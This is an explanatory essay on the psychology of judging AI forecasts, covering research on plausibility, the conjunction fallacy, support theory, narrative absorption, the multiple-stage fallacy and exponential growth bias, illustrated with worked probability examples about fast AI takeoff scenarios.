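Across 60 such stories, the program's ratings correlated at 0.78 with people's average ratings, accounting for about 60% of the variation. Connell and Keane did not adjust the program's knowledge to fit these results. In a separate reading experiment, Wertgen, Richter and Rouet found that people gave lower plausibility ratings to statements that fitted their knowledge less well.

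The program has no information about how often anything happens, yet it predicts people's ratings fairly well. People gave the story about the glistening cup only 4.2 out of 10, even though plenty of cups glisten, whether or not anyone drops them. They seem to have marked it down because the second event had little to do with the first. A rating like this measures how well a story's events connect at least as much as how likely they are.

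A storyteller may therefore be able to make a story more plausible by supplying the links between its events. *Making the Implausible Plausible* (Connell, 2004) reports two experiments in which people found a normally implausible story more plausible when encouraged to connect its events. The floating cup, for instance, is easy to accept once a reader pictures the waitress standing over a full sink, although this doesn't make dropped cups any more likely to float.

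A scenario that covers several years is much longer than two sentences about a cup. Connell and Keane see no obstacle in principle to rating longer texts, but they did not try it. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, studied scenarios themselves. She collected ideas about plausibility from the philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, and tested the main hypotheses in an experiment with both quantitative and qualitative results. From this work she mapped the indicators of plausibility and how people's assessments vary with the method behind a scenario. On her account, plausibility depends partly on how a future is presented. For example, readers might find 2035 more or less plausible when it is described as a chain of dated events than when much the same 2035 is described as a box in a grid.

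### "Probable", "plausible" and "surprising"

In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether the word "plausible" broadens people's thinking. In one step of the intuitive logics method, people are asked for two "extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes. The researchers changed only the adjective in that request.

In 2021, the researchers recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person worked on two quantities: monthly deaths from COVID-19 in England six months ahead, and the median British house price a year ahead. For each quantity, people saw the latest figure, which was 2,989 deaths or £264,244, and a diagram of causes. In the diagram for deaths, vaccine protection, quarantine rules and social contact affected cases,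 then hospital admissions, then deaths. Each person got a simple diagram for one quantity and a more complex diagram for the other. People next saw one version in which every cause pushed the figure up and another in which every cause pushed it down. Finally, they gave a high value and a low value. The researchers asked one group for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and the third for "surprising" values.

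The main measure was the gap between a person's high and low values. These were the averages:

| Word | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |

For house prices, "surprising" produced about twice the range of "plausible", a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for deaths is less reliable. With the complex diagram, "surprising" gave a slightly narrower range than "plausible". With the simple diagram, the standard deviation was more than 124,000, about three times the average, so a few people must have given enormous numbers. The complexity of the diagram had no clear effect in either case.

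People gave similar values for "probable" and "plausible". For deaths, the difference was small enough to be chance. For house prices, "plausible" gave a somewhat wider range. The reported p-value was 0.039, meaning that a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would turn up about 4% of the time if the word made no difference. A test that allowed for a gap in either direction would double that to about 8%, above the usual cut-off of 5%. The experiment suggests that "plausible" widens people's thinking only slightly, if at all, and much less than planners hope.

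Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people understand the two words in much the same way, but their questionnaire complicates this. After the task, participants rated how well 11 statements described the word they had been given. In the "plausible" group, one cluster of answers included "likely to happen", "strong evidence" and "has happened many times before". Another included "follows from an understandable and compelling story", sound causal links and the absence of anything that might block the outcome. Participants could apparently tell a good story from a likely event, but when they had to give a number, they still stayed close to what they thought probable.

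The participants were not specialists, they worked alone for about 20 minutes, and the researchers supplied the diagrams. A two-day workshop of experts might produce wider ranges. The experiment also measured only how widely people spread their values, so it can't show whether "surprising" ranges are more useful, since anyone can widen a range by writing down an absurd number.

The finding suggests that readers should be cautious about assuming that "plausible" scenarios cover the extremes. Suppose a government panel asks experts for the fastest and slowest plausible progress in AI by 2030 and builds its scenarios between those two estimates. The panel may believe it has covered the extremes when the experts have given something closer to their ordinary expectations. Its scenarios would then leave out surprising futures, even though no one decided to exclude them. The Tyndall Centre (2026),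 a British climate research group that reviewed more than 80 British energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009, makes the related point that assumptions about what is plausible shape scenarios and that authors don't always state them.

### How arguments change plausibility

Plausibility depends on the links a person can see between events, so an argument should be able to change it without new facts. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this with common-sense questions in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. A dropped glass will probably break, but someone could argue that it might land on a trampoline and bounce, or that a sturdy glass might survive a short fall. Neither argument gives evidence that there is a trampoline or that the glass is sturdy.

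The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and kept the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People then rated each answer on a scale where 1 is impossible, 2 technically possible, 3 plausible, 4 likely and 5 very likely. Five people rated each answer alongside the argument for it, five alongside the argument against it and five alongside both, which makes 3,000 ratings. The ratings without any argument came from an earlier study of the same questions. These were the averages:

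| Questions and answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, right answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General knowledge, right answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General knowledge, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer always lowered its rating, by more than a full point when the answer was right. In the social questions, right answers with an argument against them were rated 2.72, slightly below the 2.81 for wrong answers with an argument in their favour.

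Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that this happens because people expect a speaker to say no more than is needed, so when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", listeners start to doubt that it is obvious. Some of the drop may instead be due to the ratings without arguments coming from a separate study. That difference can't explain the gap between ratings of answers with an argument for them and ratings of answers with one against them, because the team collected both sets in the same way.

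People are sometimes right to change their minds in response to such arguments. Someone who had forgotten that glasses can land on soft surfaces should become a little less sure that the glass will break. But GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against every answer, and people rated both right and wrong answers higher on average after reading the argument in favour than after reading the argument against. An AI scenario is something like the argument in favour, and its critics write the argument against. Someone who has read only the scenario will probably find it more plausible than if they had read only the critics, however good their common sense.

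The rating scale also shows how easily people can confuse plausibility with probability. It places "plausible" above "technically possible" and below "likely", whereas Connell and Keane's scale has "highly plausible" at its top. A future rated "plausible" might therefore be halfway up one scale or near the top of another.

### Two readers, one claim

An engineer at an AI company and the manager of a drug laboratory might both read the claim that AI will automate AI research within three years. This means that AI systems will do nearly all the work of researchers at a leading AI laboratory, including choosing what to study.

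The engineer has watched AI take over her routine programming, then finding bugs, and then experiments she used to run herself. She knows many experiments in her field produce a score within hours, so an AI system can try something, check the result and try again. Her employer saves money at every step. To her, the claim continues a process she has seen firsthand, and she can think of several ways the rest could happen.

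The manager remembers when his laboratory bought robots that tested chemical compounds a hundred times faster, but the number of useful drugs hardly changed. The hard parts were choosing which disease mechanism to pursue and waiting for trials in patients, and the robots helped with neither. When he reads that AI will automate research, he looks for the slow step the claim leaves out. To accept the claim, he has to assume that AI will develop good judgement about which questions matter, and he has never seen a machine do that.

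Connell and Keane's program can roughly quantify the difference. If the engineer has four routes to the claim, each with three conditions and none that assumes anything unfamiliar, the program's formula gives 7.1 out of 10. If the manager has two routes of the same length, and both depend on something he has to assume, it gives 3.9. These scores are not probabilities. Neither reader has made an error, since both compared the claim with the most relevant things they know.

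They can still learn from each other. The engineer could ask how much of her laboratory's time goes to choosing questions and waiting for scarce computers, since speeding up everything else won't shorten those steps. The manager could ask whether AI research has anything as slow as a trial in patients. They should also check that they are judging the same claim. If the engineer was thinking only of programming and running experiments, they might agree about those tasks and disagree only about choosing what to study. Their ratings should move closer together after this conversation. If the ratings don't, one of the two may be relying on something other than knowledge of research.

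### When fit is good evidence

A poor fit with prior knowledge is often a good reason to doubt a claim. Suppose that half of all treatments with a well-understood mechanism work, but only one in a hundred far-fetched treatments does. Suppose also that 80% of treatments that work test positive in a study, as do 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 well-understood treatments, 40 that work and 2.5 that don't will test positive, so one that tests positive has a 94% chance of working. Out of 100 far-fetched treatments, 0.8 that work and about 5 that don't will test positive, so one that tests positive has only a 14% chance. The studies are equally good, but a reader is right to trust the second result less. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* reports that explaining why a treatment is implausible moved people in the right direction, making them less inclined to believe far-fetched results.

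The calculation works because it draws on many treatments whose results are known, and because the next treatment works on the same kind of body as the earlier ones. Fit is weaker evidence when either condition fails.

Readers may judge plausibility using knowledge that is too thin or too recent to be much of a guide. In *Mere Plausibility Enhances Comprehension*, Abendroth and Richter (2021) showed people different versions of a video about an unfamiliar scientific debate, then had them read texts from both sides a few minutes later. The video changed how plausible the texts seemed, and people better understood the text that agreed with it. Similarly, someone whose picture of AI comes from one podcast may find the next article plausible mainly because it repeats the podcast.

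The world may also change in a way that makes sound experience less relevant. The drug manager's experience comes from research in which people chose the questions, and the claim is that people will stop choosing them. He may still be right, because slow steps are common in all kinds of work. But that depends on how similar AI research is to drug research, and he can't settle that by how implausible the claim feels.

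This problem gets worse towards the end of a long scenario. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, Nordmann uses "plausibility squared" for judgements about what is plausible in an imagined world that is itself only more or less plausible. Suppose a scenario has the American government take over an AI company in 2029, after AI has automated most research. A reader may reject this because it seems out of character, though no government has yet faced that situation. Another reader may accept it because it follows from the earlier chapters, and forget that the events in them may never happen.

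## Why can a detailed story of rapid AI progress feel likely?

A scenario has to describe who acts, in what order and for what reasons. Each added detail can make the story more convincing, but it also makes the story less probable, because it is one more thing that could be wrong. Psychologists have found several mechanisms that produce this effect, some much better established than others. Still, readers are sometimes right to become more confident after reading a detailed story.

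### How details multiply

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Since P(B given A) can't be more than 1, the product P(A) × P(B given A) can't be larger than P(A). By the same reasoning, it can't be larger than P(B).

Suppose a fast-takeoff story has five steps, and a reader gives each one an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened:

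| Step | Chance that the story is still on track |
|---|---|
| One company gets well ahead of its rivals | 80% |
| Its AI takes over the company's programming | 64% |
| The AI takes over the rest of the company's research | 51% |
| Superintelligence follows within a year | 41% |
| The government leaves the company in charge | 33% |

The reader expects each step to happen, yet the whole story has only about a one-in-three chance of coming true. If the story also sets the last step in a particular year, and the reader gives that year a 25% chance, the probability falls to 8%. If it also names China as the main rival, which the reader considers 70% likely, the probability falls below 6%.

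In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that futurists should justify each detail of their forecasts. When someone describes a nanotechnology arms race that starts because China rejects an international agreement, he asks how they know it will be China. He suggests measuring improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim with a 1 in 2 chance has one bit of improbability, and a claim with a 1 in 16 chance has four. If neither affects the other, the chance that both are true is 1 in 32, or five bits.

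People often seem to average the likelihoods of two claims when judging how likely both are to be true. In a 1981 experiment that Yudkowsky cites, 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support for local governments than to support unwed mothers. Supporting unwed mothers didn't sound like Reagan, but cutting support for local governments did, and that seems to have made the combination feel more likely.

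### The invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters make this mistake. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts and many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen in 1983.

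The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.) The second event is a special case of the first, but the forecasters who judged it gave it more than three times the probability. Students made a similar error when they gave a 2.2% probability to a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America, and 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

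Tversky and Kahneman traced much of this effect to causal links. In one problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers removed the link by asking about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, the error rate fell to 29%.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, then ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a cause or motive tends to have this effect when it explains the event reasonably well, seems fairly likely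 in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted.

For someone new to the subject, the feedback loop in a fast-takeoff story meets all three conditions. The claim that AI will go from human level to far beyond it in a year sounds strange when no reason is given. It sounds much less strange if AI takes over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. The loop explains the speed, which is the part of the story that most needs explaining. But the version with the loop can't be more probable than the bare claim, which covers takeoffs from every cause, including the loop.

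### Do people misunderstand the question?

Some critics think that people in these experiments are sensibly answering a different question. For example, they might read "A and B" as "B given A". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking students about a survey of men in British Columbia. The students estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65% of students, and those students put it at 45% on average. Another group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59%. So the first group had not simply answered the conditional question, though the conditional figure may have raised their estimates.

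Readers can easily make the same mistake with a long scenario. They judge each step by whether it would follow from what has just happened. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of following from the last, each step will seem likely, but the whole story has about a 35% chance of happening.

Another possibility is that people read the shorter statement as excluding the longer one, so that "relations break down" means "relations break down without an invasion". Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a question about the tennis champion Björn Borg. They asked 93 people to imagine him in the 1981 Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. They showed 56 other people possible set-by-set results and asked which fitted each description. Nearly all of them counted a match that Borg won after losing the first set as one in which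 he lost the first set.

In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) raise a stronger objection, about the word "probable". They used the best-known problem of this kind, which describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say it is more probable that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. In Munich, 15 of 18 students gave that answer. When the researchers asked the students to explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word, only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Students who were given a list of meanings often chose "possibility", "conceivability" and "plausibility".

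On this view, people assume that the experimenter has described Linda for a reason, so they look for an interpretation that makes the description matter. In another study, Hertwig and Gigerenzer first asked some students how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them a use for the description. Among students not asked to think aloud, 59% of those who had rated typicality first broke the probability rule, compared with 88% of those who went straight to probabilities. Among students asked to think aloud, the figures were 27% and 82%.

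This defence works better for students thinking about Linda than for professional forecasters choosing percentages on a scale. It also doesn't help a reader who has to make a decision. Someone who calls *AI 2027* "probable" and means that it is coherent has not broken any rule, but they still make the error if they then change careers as though it had a high probability.

### Counting people instead of judging chances

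The effect often weakens when the question asks about numbers of people. After hearing about 200 women like Linda, none of the 20 students in Hertwig and Gigerenzer's third study said that more of the women were feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. In the survey of men in British Columbia, asking for a number out of 100 instead of a percentage cut the error rate from 65% to 25%. The rate fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

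In these tests, each person judged both the larger group and the smaller one. Someone who reads a scenario usually judges only that scenario, as the forecasters in Istanbul did. Hertwig and Kahneman tested whether counting also helps when people make only one judgment, in joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as referee. They asked some people how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and asked others how many were bank tellers and feminists (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, so they also tried the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists".

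Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, later repeated the test with 1,032 people. The average estimates were:

| Experiment | Other categories judged | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2001 | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, 2001 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
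| Third, 2001 | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Replication, 2021 | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Only the second experiment supported Hertwig's explanation. The much larger replication also left out other categories, and it did not reproduce that result. So counting does not remove the error when people judge only the detailed version, and the wording of "and" seems to matter little.

The same studies also described James, an artistic dropout from a bohemian family, and asked about Republicans and Republican artists. Chandrashekar and colleagues found no effect for him, with average estimates of 18.4 for Republicans and about 15 for Republican artists. One reason may be that being an artist fitted James less strongly than being a feminist fitted Linda. People thought 36 of 100 people like James were artists, but 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists. If so, a detail has to fit very well before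 it makes an unlikely claim seem more likely.

A reader can still use counting by supplying the missing comparison. They can imagine 100 futures that start from today and ask in how many one company gets well ahead, then in how many of those its AI takes over programming. With the figures in the first table, the count goes from 80 to 64, 51, 41 and 33, and it can never go up.

### Errors with money at stake

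People make the same mistake when the question doesn't contain the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of students playing for real money chose the longer one, because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

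Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, used a game with coloured chips. In one version, a single player must draw a blue chip from a bag with two blue and eight red. Both members of an opposing two-person team must draw blue, one from an identical bag and the other from a bag with eight blue and two red, so the single player's chance is 20% and the team's is 16%. In an earlier study that they cite, 29% of adults backed the team. When the single player's bag held eight blue chips, only 9% did. Some of the 29% may have been guessing between two close numbers. But in Marshall and Meins's own experiments, adults who made this mistake more often also tended to make more mistakes about descriptions of people. Thinking aloud reduced the mistakes about people but not those about chips.

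*Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied predictions that people cared about. In the two days before the 2024 American presidential election, participants valued bets that paid $5 if a candidate won, if the economy got better or worse, or if both happened. When participants saw the two outcomes as both good or both bad, they valued the combined bet more highly than one of its parts 42% to 44% of the time. When they saw one as good and the other as bad, they did so 32% to 33% of the time. In their stated probabilities, they made the same error more than 60% of the time for matching outcomes and nearly 30% of the time for mixed ones.

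Miao and colleagues calculate that random choices would produce an error rate of about 60%, so the overall rates are weak evidence. The difference between matching and mixed outcomes is more informative, and it disappeared when the economic outcome was only whether a digit would be odd or even. But ordinary slips may also explain part of this difference. A Democrat who gave Harris a 50% chance, and was nearly certain that the economy would improve under her, should have put the combination at just under 50%. A small slip would push that estimate above 50%, but it would take a far larger slip to do the same for a combination that the same person thought almost impossible.

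If the effect carries over to AI, people may find it easier to believe a future in which everything goes wrong, or everything goes right, than one that mixes the two. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* combines bad developments in technology and politics. These may well have common causes, which can make the combination more probable than if they were independent, but it can't be more probable than the least likely of them.

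### Listing one outcome's details and not the others'

Besides adding details to one outcome, a scenario usually leaves the alternatives vague. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. In their theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person can think of for it. The judged probability of A against B is A's share of the total:

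P(A rather than B) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Listing the possibilities that a description covers, which the theory calls unpacking, usually increases the description's support. Suppose a reader's support is 3 for "fast takeoff by 2030" and 7 for "anything else", which gives takeoff a 30% chance. A scenario that spells out how takeoff happens might raise the 3 to 7 and the probability to 50%. If the reader instead saw a list of what else could happen, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, a collapse in investment, or research that has to wait for slow experiments, the 7 might rise to 12 and the probability of takeoff would fall to 20%. Either change could happen even if the reader already knew all these facts.

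Doctors in one study gave a set of diagnoses a higher total probability when more of them were named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest saw a longer list that also named three other conditions, including appendicitis. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, while the three added conditions and "none of the above" totalled 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

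The doctors may have forgotten appendicitis until they saw it, but forgetting can't explain the same team's second result. The team told 52 expert physicians about a man with a heart attack and asked each for the probability of one outcome. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for surviving that but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These add up to 164%. Tetlock's experts gave a similar total for the future of Canada, but they contradicted themselves, whereas each physician judged only one outcome. None of the physicians could have forgotten that a patient may live for five years or fifteen. They seem to have given an outcome more weight because the question named it.

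Longer lists also affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues found that 20% of medical students would order a brain scan for a patient with a headache when the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% would when it also named four other conditions. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced accountants judged a hypothesis about a client to be more than twice as likely when it was split into four equivalent ones.

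Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. For AI, that would mean reading a fast-takeoff scenario alongside an equally detailed account of a decade of slow progress, with its own companies, dates and reasons. Comparing a 70-page story with the words "or progress might be slower" favors the story merely because it is more detailed.

### Imagining, explaining and being absorbed

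Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. A second experiment, on a college football team's coming season, gave a similar result.

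In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed this work along with experiments in which people explained why something might happen. He argued that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true will increase their confidence in it. While they do, the hypothesis shapes how they see the problem, which affects how they interpret evidence and what further evidence they look for.

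Reading a dated scenario is a task of this kind. To follow what OpenBrain does in the second half of 2027, a reader has to accept what it did in the first half. Readers spend an hour, and writers spend months, working out what the characters will do next. Both spend much less time on whether the characters would ever be in that position.

Stories may also affect belief by absorbing people. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) call this absorption "transportation", a combination of attention, mental imagery and feeling. In their experiments, people who were more absorbed in a story held beliefs closer to those it implied and marked fewer passages as ringing false. Labeling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

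Absorption might partly be a result of belief, since a reader who thinks the premise is silly will find it harder to get involved. Green and Brock tested this in one experiment by using reading instructions to reduce absorption, and readers' beliefs also moved away from the story. The average effect of stories is modest. Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined 37 tests of beliefs in *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives on Beliefs, Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors*. The correlation between reading or watching a narrative and holding beliefs that matched it was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in belief.

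Style could therefore add some credibility to a scenario written to be engaging, like Scott Alexander's version of *AI 2027*, as the critic Gary Marcus has charged. A correlation of 0.17 is small, so style alone probably doesn't explain why some readers accept a fast takeoff. But absorbed readers are less likely to stop and object at a weak step in the argument, so absorption could still matter there.

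### When a story is real evidence

The forecasters in Istanbul may have learned something from the question about Poland. Suppose an analyst could think of no reason for the superpowers to suspend relations, and put the chance at 0.14%. When she reads the question, she is reminded that Russia might invade Poland. If she gives the invasion a 1% chance, and a 40% chance that suspension would follow, the probability of both is 0.4%. She should raise her estimate for suspension from any cause to at least that.

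In this case, the detailed question would have corrected an oversight. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The experiment shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which group was closer to the truth. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

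A fast-takeoff story can inform a reader in the same way. Someone who assumed that very rapid progress would need a scientific genius may not have considered that AI could speed up the work of improving AI. Once they see this mechanism, they have good reason to think a fast takeoff is more likely.

How much a feedback loop should raise a reader's estimate of rapid progress depends on the loop's strength, but a story can make a weak loop sound as convincing as a strong one. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build the second. If each generation works twice as fast as the last on equally hard problems, the next steps take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and the whole series ends within two years. If each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, every step takes 12 months and progress never accelerates. Both stories describe AI that builds better AI, so a reader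 needs measurements of how fast the work speeds up and how fast the problems get harder to choose between them.

A reader should therefore adjust their estimate once for learning about the mechanism, and not again for every scene that illustrates it. They can check this by asking whether a one-page description of the mechanism, without characters or dates, would have changed their mind as much.

Detail can also make a forecast more useful. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, though the wider range is more likely to be right. A forecast that names years and causes gives readers more to use and check, but it is less likely to be right than a vaguer one.

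### The multiple-stage fallacy

Someone who has learned to distrust long stories can make the opposite mistake. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of at most about 1.6%.

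By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%. The 2% might have been a reasonable estimate in August, and unlikely things sometimes happen. The clearer mistake was to keep the later stages at 50%. A candidate who has survived four stages has proved stronger than he first seemed, so his chances at the fifth should be higher.

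The same applies to AI. If a critic gives each of five linked steps a 50% chance and multiplies the figures as though the steps were independent, the result is 3%. But if the first step has a 50% chance and each later one has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the result is 20%:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

When the steps in a story share a cause, each step that happens can make the later ones more likely. Suppose a story has five steps, and there is a 50% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is easy, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, each step on its own has a 50% chance. Once the first step has happened, the chance that research is easy to automate rises to 90%, and the chance of the second step rises to 82%. After two steps, the third has an 89% chance. The chance that all five happen is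 about 30%, compared with the 3% you would get by multiplying five 50% chances together.

Dividing a story into many steps can also mislead when people avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a 97% chance, all ten will happen about 74% of the time. A cautious person who gives each step 85% will get about 20%. Each estimate looks modest, and splitting the steps further can lower the result even more. *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that such arguments may be especially persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy, because they have learned to expect a low answer.

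Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes from this that nobody should estimate probabilities by multiplying stages, which he calls "a doomed methodology". The multiplication is correct when the conditional probabilities are correct. People who give up on it have to judge the story as a whole, which makes them prone to the errors that the forecasters and the physicians made. It makes more sense to keep the method, but to picture a world in which the earlier stages have already happened before choosing each probability.

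### Many routes to one ending

Even a correct multiplication gives only the probability of that particular story. The story in the first table has a 33% chance, but it ends with the government leaving the company in charge. If the government takes over instead, the story is wrong, but superintelligence has still arrived. The first four steps, which are enough for superintelligence, have a 41% chance. There is also a 20% chance that no company gets well ahead. Suppose that in that case there is a 40% chance that several close rivals reach superintelligence in the same period. That adds 8 percentage points, for a total chance of superintelligence of 49%.

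A 20-step scenario with exact dates might have a one-in-a-million chance of coming true, but so might every other scenario of that length, including those in which not much happens. A wrong name or month in *AI 2027* is therefore almost no evidence about whether a fast takeoff will occur. Proof that AI can't take over AI research would be much stronger evidence, because many other routes to a fast takeoff also depend on AI doing that research.

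People tend to underrate outcomes that can happen in many ways. Tversky and Kahneman note that people who judge likelihood by imagining scenarios favour a chain of likely steps, such as a careful plan succeeding, over an equally probable outcome with many unlikely causes, such as the plan failing. A reader with a fast-takeoff story in mind may therefore underrate the many small things that could interrupt it, while a reader who has found a flaw in the story may underrate all the other ways to reach the same ending.

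Listing many routes to an outcome can make it seem more likely than it is, an error that *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* compares to the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose someone lists 20 independent routes to a fast takeoff and gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one occurs is then 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. If the true chance of each is 1%, the total is only 18%. An error of four percentage points on each route is easy to miss, and support theory predicts that people will overrate the routes simply because the list spells them out.

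The routes are also unlikely to be independent. If all 20 require AI to take over most AI research, and that has a 30% chance, then the chance that at least one of them happens is at most 30%, even if someone adds more routes with the same requirement.

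## Why do forecasts of rapid AI progress strike many readers as implausible?

Some readers don't believe a fast-takeoff story, however well its steps connect. Their doubt may come from a mistake, such as underestimating how fast a doubling quantity grows, from a good reason, such as the many earlier predictions about AI that failed, or from both. If it comes from both, the mistake doesn't make the good reason any weaker.

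### Underestimating repeated doubling

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying by the same factor. Suppose AI could do tasks that take a skilled person half an hour six months ago, can do one-hour tasks now, and goes on doubling every six months. A reader who thinks in straight lines will add another half hour every six months:

| Years from now | Adding half an hour each time | Doubling each time |
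|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 3 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 4 hours | 64 hours |
| 5 | 6 hours | 1,024 hours |

The two readers' forecasts differ little for one year ahead. For five years ahead, one reader expects AI to be able to finish most of a day's work alone, while the other expects it to finish six months' work.

In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend exponential series and graphs by intuition. A series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the last, reaches roughly 22,000 five steps later. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their estimates.

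Stango and Zinman (2009) linked the error to household borrowing and saving in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*. Someone who repays a $1,000 loan in 12 monthly payments of $100 may think the interest rate is 20%. It is about 35% a year, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households that made larger errors of this kind borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences between them.

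Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found in late March 2020 that Americans thought the coronavirus was spreading more linearly than it was. Telling people to avoid this bias raised their estimates and their support for social distancing, which is more encouraging than the result from 1975. Schonger and Sele (2020) got a similar improvement in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* by describing growth as a doubling time instead of a percentage.

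In all these studies the growth rate was given or could be looked up, but people disagree about the rate for AI. If the doubling in the table takes a year instead of six months, AI reaches 32-hour tasks after five years, and the straight-line reader's estimate of six hours is off by much less. Growth can also stop. So the bias can explain why someone underrates a trend, but it isn't evidence that the trend will continue.

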